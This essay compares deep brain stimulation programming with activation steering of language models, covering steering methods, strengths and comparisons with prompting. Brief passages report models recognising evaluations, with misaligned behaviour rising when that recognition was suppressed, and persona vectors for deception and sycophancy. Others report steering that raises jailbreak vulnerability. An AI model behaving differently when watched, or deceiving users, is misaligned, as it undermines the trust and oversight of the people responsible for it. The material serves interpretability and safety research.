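# Lessons from deep brain stimulation programming for choosing where to steer neural networks

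## What is adjusted in deep brain stimulation and in steering a network

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), implanted electrodes deliver a steady train of electrical pulses to a small region deep in the brain. Neurologists use it mainly to treat advanced Parkinson's disease, a progressive disorder that causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. They also use it for essential tremor and for dystonia, in which muscles contract involuntarily. *Patient, target, device, and program selection for DBS in Parkinson's disease* (Wagle Shukla, Bange and Muthuraman, 2025) lists eight randomized trials. In one of them, with 156 patients in Germany and Austria, stimulation improved movement scores by about 40% over six months. After surgery, how much a patient gains depends largely on programming, in which a clinician chooses where along the electrode to stimulate and with what kind of pulse.

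Activation steering changes the behaviour of a neural network, usually a language model, while it runs. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in stages. Steering changes those numbers at one or more stages, most often by adding a fixed list of numbers (a vector), and leaves the trained network unchanged. Researchers have used it to shift the sentiment of a model's text, make a model refuse fewer requests, and suppress a model's awareness that someone is testing it.

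Anyone who stimulates a brain or steers a network has to decide where to intervene, how strongly, how to test the result and how to follow it up. Clinicians have worked on these decisions for more than thirty years, whereas most research on steering language models dates from 2022 or later. Nobody appears to have published standards for steering based on deep brain stimulation, so any such standards have to be inferred from two separate bodies of evidence. How much can be inferred depends on how closely the things clinicians adjust correspond to the things that can be adjusted in a network.

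### The implanted system and its settings

A DBS system consists of a battery-powered pulse generator under the skin and a lead, a thin wire that runs into the target region. The last centimetre or so of the lead carries several metal surfaces called contacts, which the clinician can switch on separately. Most of the leads that Wagle Shukla and colleagues compare are about 1.3 mm thick and have 4, 8 or 16 contacts, nearly all 1.5 mm long.

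These dimensions matter because the targets are small. The most common target in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus (STN), which is roughly 3–5 mm from top to bottom, 6–8 mm from front to back and 9–11 mm from side to side. Four contacts of 1.5 mm with gaps of 0.5 mm take up 7.5 mm of lead, so some of them will usually lie outside the nucleus. On older leads, each contact is a full ring, and current spreads from it in all directions. Newer directional leads divide the two middle rings into three segments of about 120 degrees each, so the clinician can direct the current to one side. Programming these leads takes longer because there are more possible electrode combinations, an increase that Wagle Shukla and colleagues put at 1,680-fold.

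Programming sets the active contacts, the amplitude, the pulse width and the frequency. The choice of contacts determines where current enters the tissue. In the simplest arrangement, one contact is the negative pole and the casing of the pulse generator is the positive pole. Using a second contact on the lead as the positive pole instead confines the field but uses more energy. Amplitude is the size of each pulse, in milliamperes (mA) or volts. Pulse width is how long each pulse lasts, in microseconds (μs), and frequency is the number of pulses per second, in hertz (Hz).

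For the STN, clinicians usually begin at 60 μs and 130 Hz and hold both constant while they vary the amplitude. At those values, current flows for 7.8 milliseconds in every second. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* (2019), a review of the clinical literature, sets out the evidence for this practice. Changing the amplitude affected movement more than changes of equal energy in pulse width or frequency. Frequencies below 50 Hz did not help, very low ones of 5–10 Hz made patients worse, and going above 185 Hz brought no significant further benefit. Patients generally tolerated pulses longer than 210 μs poorly. The starting values are still conventions, and a study of 15 patients found that pulses of 30 μs worked as well as the standard 60 μs, with a wider therapeutic window (the range of strengths between first benefit and unacceptable harm).

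There is a formula for the total electrical energy that the system delivers:

energy per second = voltage² × pulse width × frequency / impedance,

where impedance is the resistance that the electrode and the surrounding tissue present to the pulses. Doubling the voltage therefore quadruples the energy, and a clinician who halves the frequency has to raise the voltage by about 41% to keep the energy constant. But equal energy does not mean equal effect. In most studies of low-frequency stimulation for patients whose gait freezes, the frequency itself mattered more than the energy. No single number captures the "amount" of DBS.

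The effect of a given amplitude also depends on impedance in older devices, which hold the voltage constant, so the current that reaches the tissue falls as impedance rises. One group measured an average rise of 33% in the three months after implantation, which at constant voltage would cut the current by a quarter. Devices that hold the current constant avoid this, although trials have not settled whether patients do better with them. Steering has a similar problem with units.

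### What happens in a programming session

Once the surgeon has implanted the leads, the clinical team can change little besides the programming and the patient's drugs, because moving a lead takes another operation. Surgeons place leads with an average precision of 1–2 mm, and the brain can shift by 2–4 mm while the skull is open. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* reports that such errors occur in up to 40% of operations. In a nucleus 3–5 mm high, an error of 2 mm can change which contact is useful, and the clinician finds that contact through programming.

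The patient arrives for the first session after a night without Parkinson's medication, so that the drugs do not mask the effect of the current. The clinician typically tracks rigidity, the resistance felt when moving the patient's wrist, because it responds quickly and reliably. Rigidity disappears within about 20 seconds of effective stimulation and returns within a minute of switching it off. Slowness of movement responds later and can be distorted by fatigue or expectation, and tremor comes and goes on its own. The clinician tests each electrode contact alone at rising amplitude, a procedure called monopolar review, and then selects one for long-term use. The outcome still depends largely on the clinician's experience, since detailed algorithms are rare.

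Conventional DBS then runs continuously at those settings until someone changes them. Monje, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease*, describe two recent changes to this practice. Adaptive DBS records electrical activity through the implanted lead and adjusts the stimulation in response. US regulators approved the first such device for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. Remote programming lets a clinician change the settings without an in-person visit.

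### How steering works

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network of many neurons. Each layer adds its results to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Because every later layer takes this stream as input, a change at one layer can affect all the computation that follows.

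To steer the model, a researcher needs a steering direction for the behaviour in question. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, obtained one from just two prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they added the difference back while the model continued a hostile sentence, the continuation became affectionate. The more common method today averages over many examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a version in which the researcher collects activations at the last token of each prompt in two contrasting sets, such as harmful and harmless requests. The steering direction is the mean activation for one set minus the mean for the other.

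Averaging does not guarantee a good direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this method on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the averaged direction. If neither is true, the behaviour may not correspond to a single direction.

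With a direction in hand, the intervention is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + a·n·v

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and h′ is the steered version that the next layer receives. The vector v is the steering direction scaled to length one, n is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and a is the strength. A strength of 0.5 makes the added vector half as long as a typical activation.

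Many papers leave out n and write h′ = h + αv, as *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) does, so that α stands for the product a·n. The raw coefficient α is hard to interpret without knowing n, much as a voltage is hard to interpret without knowing the impedance. The lengths of residual streams differ by orders of magnitude between models and grow with depth, which is the reason *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) gives for expressing strength relative to each model's own scale. (The scale there is the typical difference between the contrasted categories, not the length of the stream, so even relative strengths need a stated unit.)

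*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, towards the concept of the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. Activations in this model have a length roughly equal to the layer number, so n is about 15, and dividing α by 15 gives a. At α = 4 (a ≈ 0.27), the model answered a request for business ideas with suggestions about food and bakeries. At α = 8 (a ≈ 0.53), it introduced itself as a large metal structure.

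The researcher also has to choose which tokens receive the vector, which can matter as much as the choice of layer. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered models towards a representation of pain. Adding the vector only to the task's tokens left 58.9% of answers identical to unsteered ones, and adding it to the answer's tokens as well, at the same strengths, reduced that share to 17.2%.

### An example in two dimensions

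Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to follow the calculation by hand. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that two prompts that show a behaviour produce the activations (9, −1) and (11, −3), and two that do not show it produce (6, −5) and (8, −7). The means are (10, −2) and (7, −6). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Let the typical activation length at this layer be n = 10.

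A new prompt arrives, with activation h = (8, −6). Its length is 10, and it happens to lie at right angles to v, since 8 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.8 = 0. The results at three strengths are:

| Strength a | Added vector a·n·v | Steered activation h′ | Length of h′ | Rotation towards v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3, 4) | (11, −2) | 11.2 | 27° |
| 1 | (6, 8) | (14, 2) | 14.1 | 45° |
| 2 | (12, 16) | (20, 10) | 22.4 | 63° |

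The rotation column matters most because the transformer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before a later layer reads it. This removes most of the increase in length but keeps the change in direction. At a = 1, the original activation and the added vector contribute equally. At a = 2, after rescaling to length one, the part that came from the prompt has shrunk from 1 to 0.45. This may help explain why very strong steering produces repetitive or meaningless text, since the later layers receive mostly the steering direction and little of what the user wrote.

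*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) uses the same right triangle to analyse the steering of single neurons. For an added vector g times as long as the residual stream, the cosine of the angle between the result and v is g/√(1 + g²). Measurements on six model architectures matched this curve to two decimal places. The triangle assumes that the residual stream starts at a right angle to v. This is realistic for most of the neurons studied, but one already had a cosine of 0.36 before any steering.

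### Variants of the method

A researcher can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it: h′ = h − (h·v)v. For the steered activation (11, −2) in the example, this subtracts (3, 4) and gives back (8, −6).

Clamping holds the component along v at a fixed value, whatever the prompt. Anthropic used it in May 2024 for Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in which the model's responses kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few recognisable features, each with its own direction. Liu's experiments change the output of a single neuron. Another method uses probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept from activations) to find the attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, and steers only those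 heads. Turner and colleagues describe this method as developed independently of their own.

Conditional steering adds the vector only when a condition is met, such as when a probe detects the unwanted behaviour. Some versions scale the strength separately for each token.

### Which controls correspond

The site and strength of deep brain stimulation have reasonably close counterparts in steering a network, but the timing of the pulses has a weaker one. Testing electrode contacts corresponds to a layer sweep, in which the researcher applies a vector at one layer after another and measures the effect each time. Turner and colleagues did this with a vector for weddings, counting wedding-related words in the output.

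| DBS | Activation steering | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Layer, attention head, neuron or token position | Contacts sit side by side in tissue; layers run in sequence, so a change at one alters the input to all later ones |
| Amplitude | Length of the added vector, a·n | More current reaches more tissue; a longer vector reaches the same layers but crowds out more of the prompt |
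| Shape of the field (ring, segment, two poles) | Steering direction v | A field has a shape and a position but no meaning |
| Pulse width and frequency | None; the nearest is the choice of tokens to steer | Nerve fibres respond to the timing of pulses, and a transformer has no such clock |
| Test stimulation of each contact | Layer sweep | A session tires the patient; a sweep can cover thousands of prompts |
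| Stimulation switched off | The same run with a = 0 | Drugs and the surgery itself still affect the patient |
| Adaptive DBS | Conditional steering | Adaptive DBS follows a signal related to the disease; a probe may read the wrong concept |

The comparison between amplitude and vector length is the most useful one, but also the easiest to overstate. A clinician can raise the amplitude, or a researcher the vector length, and watch for benefit and then harm. But too much amplitude does harm mostly by spreading current to neighbouring structures, while too long a vector disturbs every computation in the network that depends on the residual stream.

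### Medical language in research on steering

Several researchers already describe steering in medical terms, drawn more from pharmacology than from neurosurgery. Liu deliberately compares steering a neuron to giving a compound that is inert at a low dose, effective within a therapeutic window and toxic at an overdose. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also refers to a therapeutic window, and *Steering Under Compression* (2026) has "dose-response" in its subtitle. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* calls its unsteered control a "sham", the word for a pretend treatment in a clinical trial.

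Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, applies pharmacological measures to steering. Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, the amount needed for a given effect, from its efficacy, the size of the effect it can produce. They summarise potency by the EC50, the dose that gives half the maximal effect. Pinto estimated the EC50 of steering vectors in ordinary chat and in models working as agents, which use tools over several turns. To reach half effect as an agent, Gemma-3-12B needed only 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more than in chat. A comparison at one strength would have missed this, because the same vector could look stronger or weaker in the agent setting depending on the strength chosen. The medical concept is useful here because estimating an EC50 requires measuring how the effect changes with strength. Some of the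 borrowed terms are used loosely, however. Pinto uses "coherent efficacy" for whether the steered output still makes sense, which a pharmacologist would probably call tolerability.

The comparison with neurostimulation is rarer and less formal. In a video lecture transcribed as *Neurostimulation-Style Steering of LLMs*, Louapre calls steering "loosely analogous" to stimulating the brain and mentions the treatment of Parkinson's disease. Louapre compares the electrode to a hook, a short piece of code that runs each time the model reaches a given layer and adds the vector there. Louapre also describes neurostimulation as intervening on the fly without modifying the brain, which is not quite right for DBS. Unlike a hook, which leaves the model unchanged once removed, a DBS lead injures a little tissue when it is inserted. The injury alone can relieve symptoms for two weeks or longer, and in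 one study patients were still better three months after implantation without any stimulation.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to steer seven models towards aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage. Experts judged that 37 of the 90 answers steered towards one form, Broca's aphasia, were scrambled text unlike any patient's speech, so a steered model can fail in ways that clinical categories don't cover.

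The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares weak steering to an intrusive thought that a person can disregard. One commenter preferred to compare steering to a drug, which has a dosage, has effects that can be partly resisted, and raises questions of consent. Another objected that drugs act on general properties of the brain, not on the specific information it holds. No drug, for example, makes a person believe that their name is Jonas Jarlsson. On this view, a drug is more like a change in the randomness of a model's output than like a steering vector. The objection also applies to DBS, because the current delivered to the STN carries no content comparable to the Eiffel Tower concept in the vector from Louapre's demonstration.

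### Limits of the comparison

The most basic difference is that an electric field has no content, so it acts on whatever excitable tissue lies within its reach, including fibres that only pass by on their way to other parts of the brain. Clinicians can narrow the effect somewhat, since short pulses appear to spare certain thick fibres, but they cannot stimulate only the fibres that carry one kind of signal. A steering vector, by contrast, acts along one direction, which the researcher chooses for its meaning.

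Steering along a single direction can still affect more than one concept. If the model represents another concept along a unit direction u, then steering along v shifts the reading of that concept by a·n·(v·u), which is zero only when the two directions are at right angles. In the two-dimensional example, a later component that reads only the first coordinate would receive 11 instead of 8 at strength 0.5, even if that coordinate had nothing to do with the behaviour. Clinicians can use distance in millimetres to judge which structures are at risk. The corresponding quantity in a network is the overlap between directions, and nobody has a complete map of those.

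A researcher can also test a model in ways that no clinician can test a patient, by copying it, resetting it, rerunning it on the same prompt and recording every activation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added a vector at layer 40 and had the model always choose its most probable next token, so any difference between two outputs came only from the steering strength. It also included a run at strength zero to check that the software itself had not changed anything. A DBS clinician works with one brain, a limited session and a patient who gets tired. Lingering drug effects and the recent surgery make the results harder to interpret, and the lead records electrical activity only from its immediate surroundings. Some habits of DBS programming, such as relying on two or three quick signs, therefore seem to be responses to these limits, and researchers who steer models have less justification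 for them.

A DBS patient who feels tingling or a sudden low mood can say so within seconds, even if the clinician was looking for something else. Models seldom report the effects of steering in this way. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Llama-3.1-8B named the injected pain state in 0.6% of trials when the vector was applied only to the task, and in 0.3% when it was also applied to the answer, even though most answers changed in the latter condition. Models can sometimes detect steering, and training can make them better at it, but a model's failure to report a problem is currently poor evidence that steering has caused no other problems. DBS is also meant to help the person who receives it, who can ask for it to stop, whereas steering for safety mainly serves other people, such as the model's users.

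Parkinson's disease progresses under treatment. Wagle Shukla and colleagues cite a study that followed over 300 patients for 15 years, in which problems with gait, posture and speech worsened despite stimulation. Clinicians have to reprogram the stimulator as the disease advances. A deployed model's weights do not drift in this way, but the developer replaces the whole model, often within months. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 was out by February 2026. A non-rechargeable DBS battery, by comparison, typically lasts three to five years. A steering direction belongs to the activations of a particular model at a particular layer, so a new version is probably closer to a new patient than to the same patient at a later stage, and the old settings may not carry over.

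Finally, deployed models face users every day who write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested interventions that made models less prone to refuse harmless requests, while leaving general ability and the refusal of openly harmful requests intact. The same interventions made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. DBS programming offers no precedent for a side effect that appears only when someone sets out to produce it, because no one tries to defeat a patient's stimulator by choosing what to say to the patient.

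## Deciding whether steering suits the problem

Most people with Parkinson's disease are not candidates for DBS. *Deep brain stimulation in movement disorders* (Samanci, 2026) cites estimates that 10–20% of patients could benefit significantly. The operation also carries risks that drugs do not. *Subthalamic and pallidal deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Lachenmayer, Mürset and colleagues, 2021) pooled published studies and found median rates of 3.1% for bleeding inside the skull and 5.1% for infection. Clinical teams therefore decide whether stimulation suits a patient before deciding where to put the lead.

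It matters whether steering suits the problem, even though a failed steering vector injures nobody and a researcher can try one in an afternoon. Some behaviours respond poorly to steering, and a prompt sometimes works better.

### How clinicians select patients for DBS

Samanci describes a broad consensus on selecting patients, though there is no strict guideline. The patient should have a confirmed diagnosis, more than five years of disease, a clear response to the drug levodopa, and disabling movement symptoms that persist on the best available medication. Dementia, unstable mental illness and poor general health count against surgery.

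The diagnosis matters because several other diseases resemble Parkinson's. Multiple system atrophy, for example, can cause similar stiffness and slowness, but there is no evidence that DBS helps. Most of these diseases can be told apart from Parkinson's within four or five years of the first symptoms, so when the diagnosis is in doubt, a team may wait that long.

Doctors are expected to optimise medication before turning to DBS. Samanci also warns against treating DBS as a last resort, since some doctors refer unsuitable patients simply because everything else has failed. That doesn't show that stimulation will work.

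Wagle Shukla and colleagues suggest asking patients to name the three or four symptoms they most want to improve. The answer affects where the surgeon operates, so a team can't choose a site sensibly until it has settled which symptom to treat. Samanci recommends part of the thalamus for a patient with severe tremor and few other symptoms. The globus pallidus internus (GPi) is the usual choice for severe dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that levodopa can cause. The STN suits younger patients who need to cut their medication.

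### Predicting benefit from the response to levodopa

Levodopa replaces some of the dopamine the patient's brain no longer makes. To test the response, a clinician scores the patient's movement after a night without the drug, gives a dose, and scores it again. The clinician uses part III of the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (UPDRS-III), which adds up 27 items marked from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse symptoms. Many centres look for the score to fall by at least 30%. They make an exception for tremor that levodopa doesn't control, because such tremor is a reason to operate.

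Across groups of patients, the test predicts benefit fairly well. Lachenmayer and colleagues pooled UPDRS-III scores from 38 studies of STN stimulation and found that stimulation without medication lowered the score by 50.5% from its unmedicated level before surgery. In the 32 studies that allowed a comparison, average responses to levodopa and to stimulation correlated at 0.69.

Predictions for individual patients are much weaker. Wolke, Becktepe and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Levodopa Challenge in Predicting the Outcome*, examined 429 patients from Kiel, Berlin and Toronto. Improvement on levodopa correlated with improvement from stimulation at just under 0.6 when measured in points, but at only 0.21 when measured in percentages. The correlation for points is higher partly because patients who start with high scores have more points to lose under either treatment. A patient's predicted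 result could span as much as 30 points, and a change of 5 points is already clinically important. Wolke and colleagues still consider the test useful for excluding people who do not respond to levodopa.

Even that use has exceptions. Lee, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiating effects of levodopa and subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*, studied 395 patients at one American centre, 71 of whom fell short of the 30% threshold. For most symptoms, those 71 improved more with stimulation than they had with levodopa. But their doctors had picked them for particular reasons, most often tremor that resisted medication, so the result doesn't justify dropping the threshold for everyone.

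### Symptoms that respond well and badly

Lee and colleagues also compared the two treatments symptom by symptom. The table gives the average change in score across all 395 patients, and larger decreases mean more improvement. Axial symptoms affect the trunk and midline, and include problems with gait, balance, posture and speech.

| Symptom group | Levodopa | STN stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | −3.65 | −3.48 |
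| Slowness of the hands | −4.29 | −3.85 |
| Slowness of the legs | −1.18 | −0.91 |
| Tremor, upper body | −3.43 | −3.84 |
| Tremor, lower body | −1.25 | −1.06 |
| Axial symptoms | −5.41 | −2.65 |

Stimulation roughly matched levodopa on everything except axial symptoms, which it improved about half as much. Among patients whose upper-body tremor had improved on levodopa, 82% did at least as well with stimulation, compared with 29% for axial symptoms.

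Speech responds worst. *Effect of deep brain stimulation on motor complications in Parkinson's disease* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies with 1,082 patients and found clear gains in tremor, rigidity and slowness but none in speech. The pattern is similar at the GPi. *Effects of globus pallidus internus deep brain stimulation on freezing of gait* reports that in 46 patients the median tremor score fell from 6.5 to 0, but postural stability did not improve. Some benefits also fade. *Ventral STN stimulation is associated with improved axial motor outcomes* cites an analysis in which gains in balance and gait shrank over the years, while gains in tremor and rigidity lasted.

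A total score can hide these differences. If improvements in tremor and rigidity account for most of the drop in the UPDRS-III score, a patient can count as a success and still be unable to walk safely.

### Which behaviours respond to steering

Steering also works better on some targets than on others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for the opposite or a neutral manner, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. They steered at layer 15 with the usual difference of means. GPT-4.1 scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, for coherence and for relevance. For comparison, Bas and Novak also told the unsteered model how to behave.

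| Group of behaviours | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In a fifth group, style and format, steering reliably produced double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to impersonate Marie Curie.

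That conclusion is plausible, but the ranking behind it is uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, archetypes and style cues peaked highest, while personality and misalignment peaked lower, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the table. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both analyses. Bas and Novak also steered at a single layer, and another layer might suit the weaker groups better.

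The behaviour scores also don't measure how steering affected the rest of the answer. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Many steered answers displayed the trait but strayed from the question.

As the first step in mapping side effects, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, applied a stricter test to a larger set of 67 behaviours. A behaviour passed if steering moved its score significantly in the intended direction on at least one of six sets of prompts, and did not move it significantly in the wrong direction on any of them. In each of Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, 52 behaviours passed (78%), and in Qwen2.5-7B, 47 passed (70%).

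For Gemma-3-4B, refusing borderline requests, detecting harmful intent and resisting a false premise in a user's question all passed. Following a required format, obeying stated constraints and imitating a style failed, which fits the uneven results for formatting in Bas and Novak's study. Withholding precise operational detail on a risky topic also failed. Steering can therefore control one safety behaviour, such as refusing, but not a similar-sounding one, such as withholding detail.

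Ong and colleagues caution that a failure applies to a particular layer and range of strengths, and is not a fixed property of the behaviour. Models' habit of checking their own answers, for instance, passed the test in two models but had no usable range of strengths in the third. The test also requires a statistically significant shift but sets no minimum size, so a behaviour can pass even if steering changes it only slightly.

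The rule about wrong-way shifts addresses a problem that researchers have known about since 2024. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues found many behaviours that they could not steer with any combination of layer and strength. Bas and Novak recount that for some behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Superficial biases in the data also explained a good part of the effect on individual inputs. An average can hide all of this. If a vector raises the score by 2 points on 70 inputs and lowers it by 2 points on 30, the average gain of 0.8 points doesn't show that any inputs got worse.

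### Predicting whether steering will work

Steering has no established equivalent of the levodopa test. One candidate, the distance between activations with and without the behaviour, can be measured before steering but had almost no correlation with success (−0.045) across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours. Braun's earlier finding that well-separated examples steer more reliably may not contradict this, because two groups can have distant averages and still overlap if each is widely scattered.

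Another candidate test is whether the model can produce the behaviour when prompted. This is closer to the levodopa test, because it uses one treatment to predict the response to another. But prompting had its best score on public figures (89.1), where steering had its worst (51.4). Success with a prompt shows that the model can produce the behaviour, but it does not show that a single direction controls it.

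Researchers probably also need to distinguish model failures that look alike, as clinicians do with diseases. A model may agree with a false claim because it defers to the user or because it does not know that the claim is false. If Bas and Novak are right about dispositions and knowledge, steering might correct the deference but could not supply the missing fact. A researcher can separate the two cases by asking the model about each claim without indicating what the user believes, and keeping only the claims it rejects.

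### What laboratories have used steering for

Much of the published laboratory work comes from Anthropic. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, using questions and contrasting instructions written by a language model. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can unintentionally strengthen such traits. Subtracting a trait's direction afterwards weakened the trait, but could also reduce the model's general ability.

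Chen and colleagues had more success preventing the trait when they added a vector towards it during fine-tuning and removed the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it, so less of the trait remains without the vector.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, studies how models drift out of their usual character during a conversation. They recorded activations while models played a wide range of characters, and found a direction that separates the helpful assistant from the other characters. Models tended to drift from the assistant character in emotionally intense conversations and in discussions about their own nature. To counter this, they limited the component along this direction to its normal range and otherwise left the activations alone. This reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that rely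 on role-play, with little effect on scores on tests of ability.

Anthropic has also used steering to test models before release. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests in which the model recognised that it was being evaluated, so good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Researchers reran some of the tests while suppressing internal representations linked to this recognition, and in some cases misaligned behaviour became more common.

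Each of these cases has a reason not to rely on a prompt. A user can write a jailbreak that overrides an instruction, and telling the model that a situation is real might make it less likely to treat the situation as real. The evidence for steering is weaker where a prompt would be a natural choice.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) provide the most useful recent comparison of steering with prompting in *Steer Like the LLM*, because they hold coherence constant. They steered three models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones. They then compared how strongly the answers showed each trait, on a scale of 0 to 100.

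| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned steering, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Learned steering, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The ordinary steering vector did far worse than a prompt in all three models. Bas and Novak found steering and prompting about equal on misalignment, but their steered answers were much less coherent. Given the ordinary vector's poor results, much of that equality may have depended on accepting the loss of coherence.

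The learned method grew out of a study of what prompts do to activations. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same answer through a model with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary vector changes them all equally. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

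h′ = h + α·λ(h)·v, with λ(h) = max(0, h·w + b)

α still sets the overall strength, and training adjusts the direction v, the weights w and the number b so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. When h·w + b is negative, λ is zero and the token's activations don't change. In a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, steering every layer this way requires training about 262,000 numbers, compared with the model's eight billion parameters.

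On instructions about format, prompting beat every steering method in two of four models and lost narrowly or moderately in the other two. Some instructions also seem to need more than one steering direction. The best results came from adding learned steering at a single layer to a prompt, which raised accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points over the prompt alone but lowered coherence by up to 6 points.

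Heyman and Vandeputte compare steering with fine-tuning only on AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary vector scored 0.178, full fine-tuning 0.714 and prompting 0.731. The best version of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.793, and learned steering at all layers scored highest, at 0.871. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, learned steering again came first, at 1.120, while prompting scored 1.075 and the ordinary vector 0.322.

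So steering can match or beat the alternatives, but the version that does so requires training. For the persona traits, it learns from answers produced by a successful prompt, so anyone who can use it already has a prompt that works. These experiments also measure how well a method brings out a trait, while safety work more often aims to suppress one. A method that succeeds at the first won't necessarily succeed at the second.

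### A standard for deciding to steer

The clinical record and the steering experiments together suggest that, before searching for a site, researchers should write down the target behaviour, how to measure it, the smallest change worth having, and which simpler alternatives they have tried, with the results. This standard is an inference, and nobody has tested it as a procedure.

The target should be narrow. A target such as "safer answers" has the same weakness as a total movement score, because it can improve while the part that matters does not. "Agrees less often with false claims that the model rejects when asked neutrally" is specific enough to test, and Ong and colleagues' result for false premises gives some reason to expect steering can affect it. The evaluation should also measure coherence, relevance, and the share of inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

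Researchers need to define the smallest worthwhile change before they search for a steering setting, because the definition can determine whether a result counts as a success. Wolke and colleagues defined an adequate result from DBS in two ways, as a fall in UPDRS-III of at least 33% or of at least 5 points. A patient whose score falls from 41 to 33 meets only the second definition. Similarly, if steering reduces a behavior from 10% to 7% of answers, the change is either a 30% reduction or three percentage points, and a researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the results can pick whichever sounds better. The risk is greater in steering than in DBS, since a search across dozens of layers and strengths will probably find an apparent improvement by chance.

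The alternatives should include at least a carefully written prompt and, where the researcher can train the model, fine-tuning. The researcher should evaluate steering and each alternative on the same measure at the same level of coherence. If a prompt already achieves the smallest worthwhile change, steering is justified only if it provides something the prompt can't, such as resistance to users who try to override it, and the researcher should test for that directly.

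## Testing candidate sites one by one

Anatomy narrows the search for the best place to stimulate but does not identify the exact site. In *Outcomes from deep brain stimulation targeting subthalamic nucleus and caudal zona incerta* (2019), Mostofi, Evans and colleagues aimed each lead so that its four contacts would cover both the subthalamic nucleus (STN) and the caudal zona incerta, a small region just behind it. In 40 patients, half of the contacts that clinicians chose lay inside the STN, 24% just above it, 21% in the caudal zona incerta and 5% to one side. Movement improved by similar amounts in the three larger groups, and patients' symptoms before surgery did not predict which location would suit them, so the clinicians had to find the right contact by trying them.

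Researchers who steer a network face a similar search across its layers. They can test far more sites than a clinician can, but a flawed test can still easily lead them to choose the wrong one.

### How a monopolar review works

In a monopolar review, the clinician switches on one contact at a time and keeps pulse width and frequency at their usual starting values. The clinician then raises the amplitude in steps of 0.1–0.5 mA, examining the patient at each step, until side effects appear or the amplitude reaches a limit, usually 5 mA.

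Rigidity is the usual guide, but according to *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders*, no single sign is enough. The clinician should pick two or three tests that fit the patient's symptoms and repeat them in the same way throughout. Finger tapping and alternating hand movements are useful because the clinician can measure them with a stopwatch.

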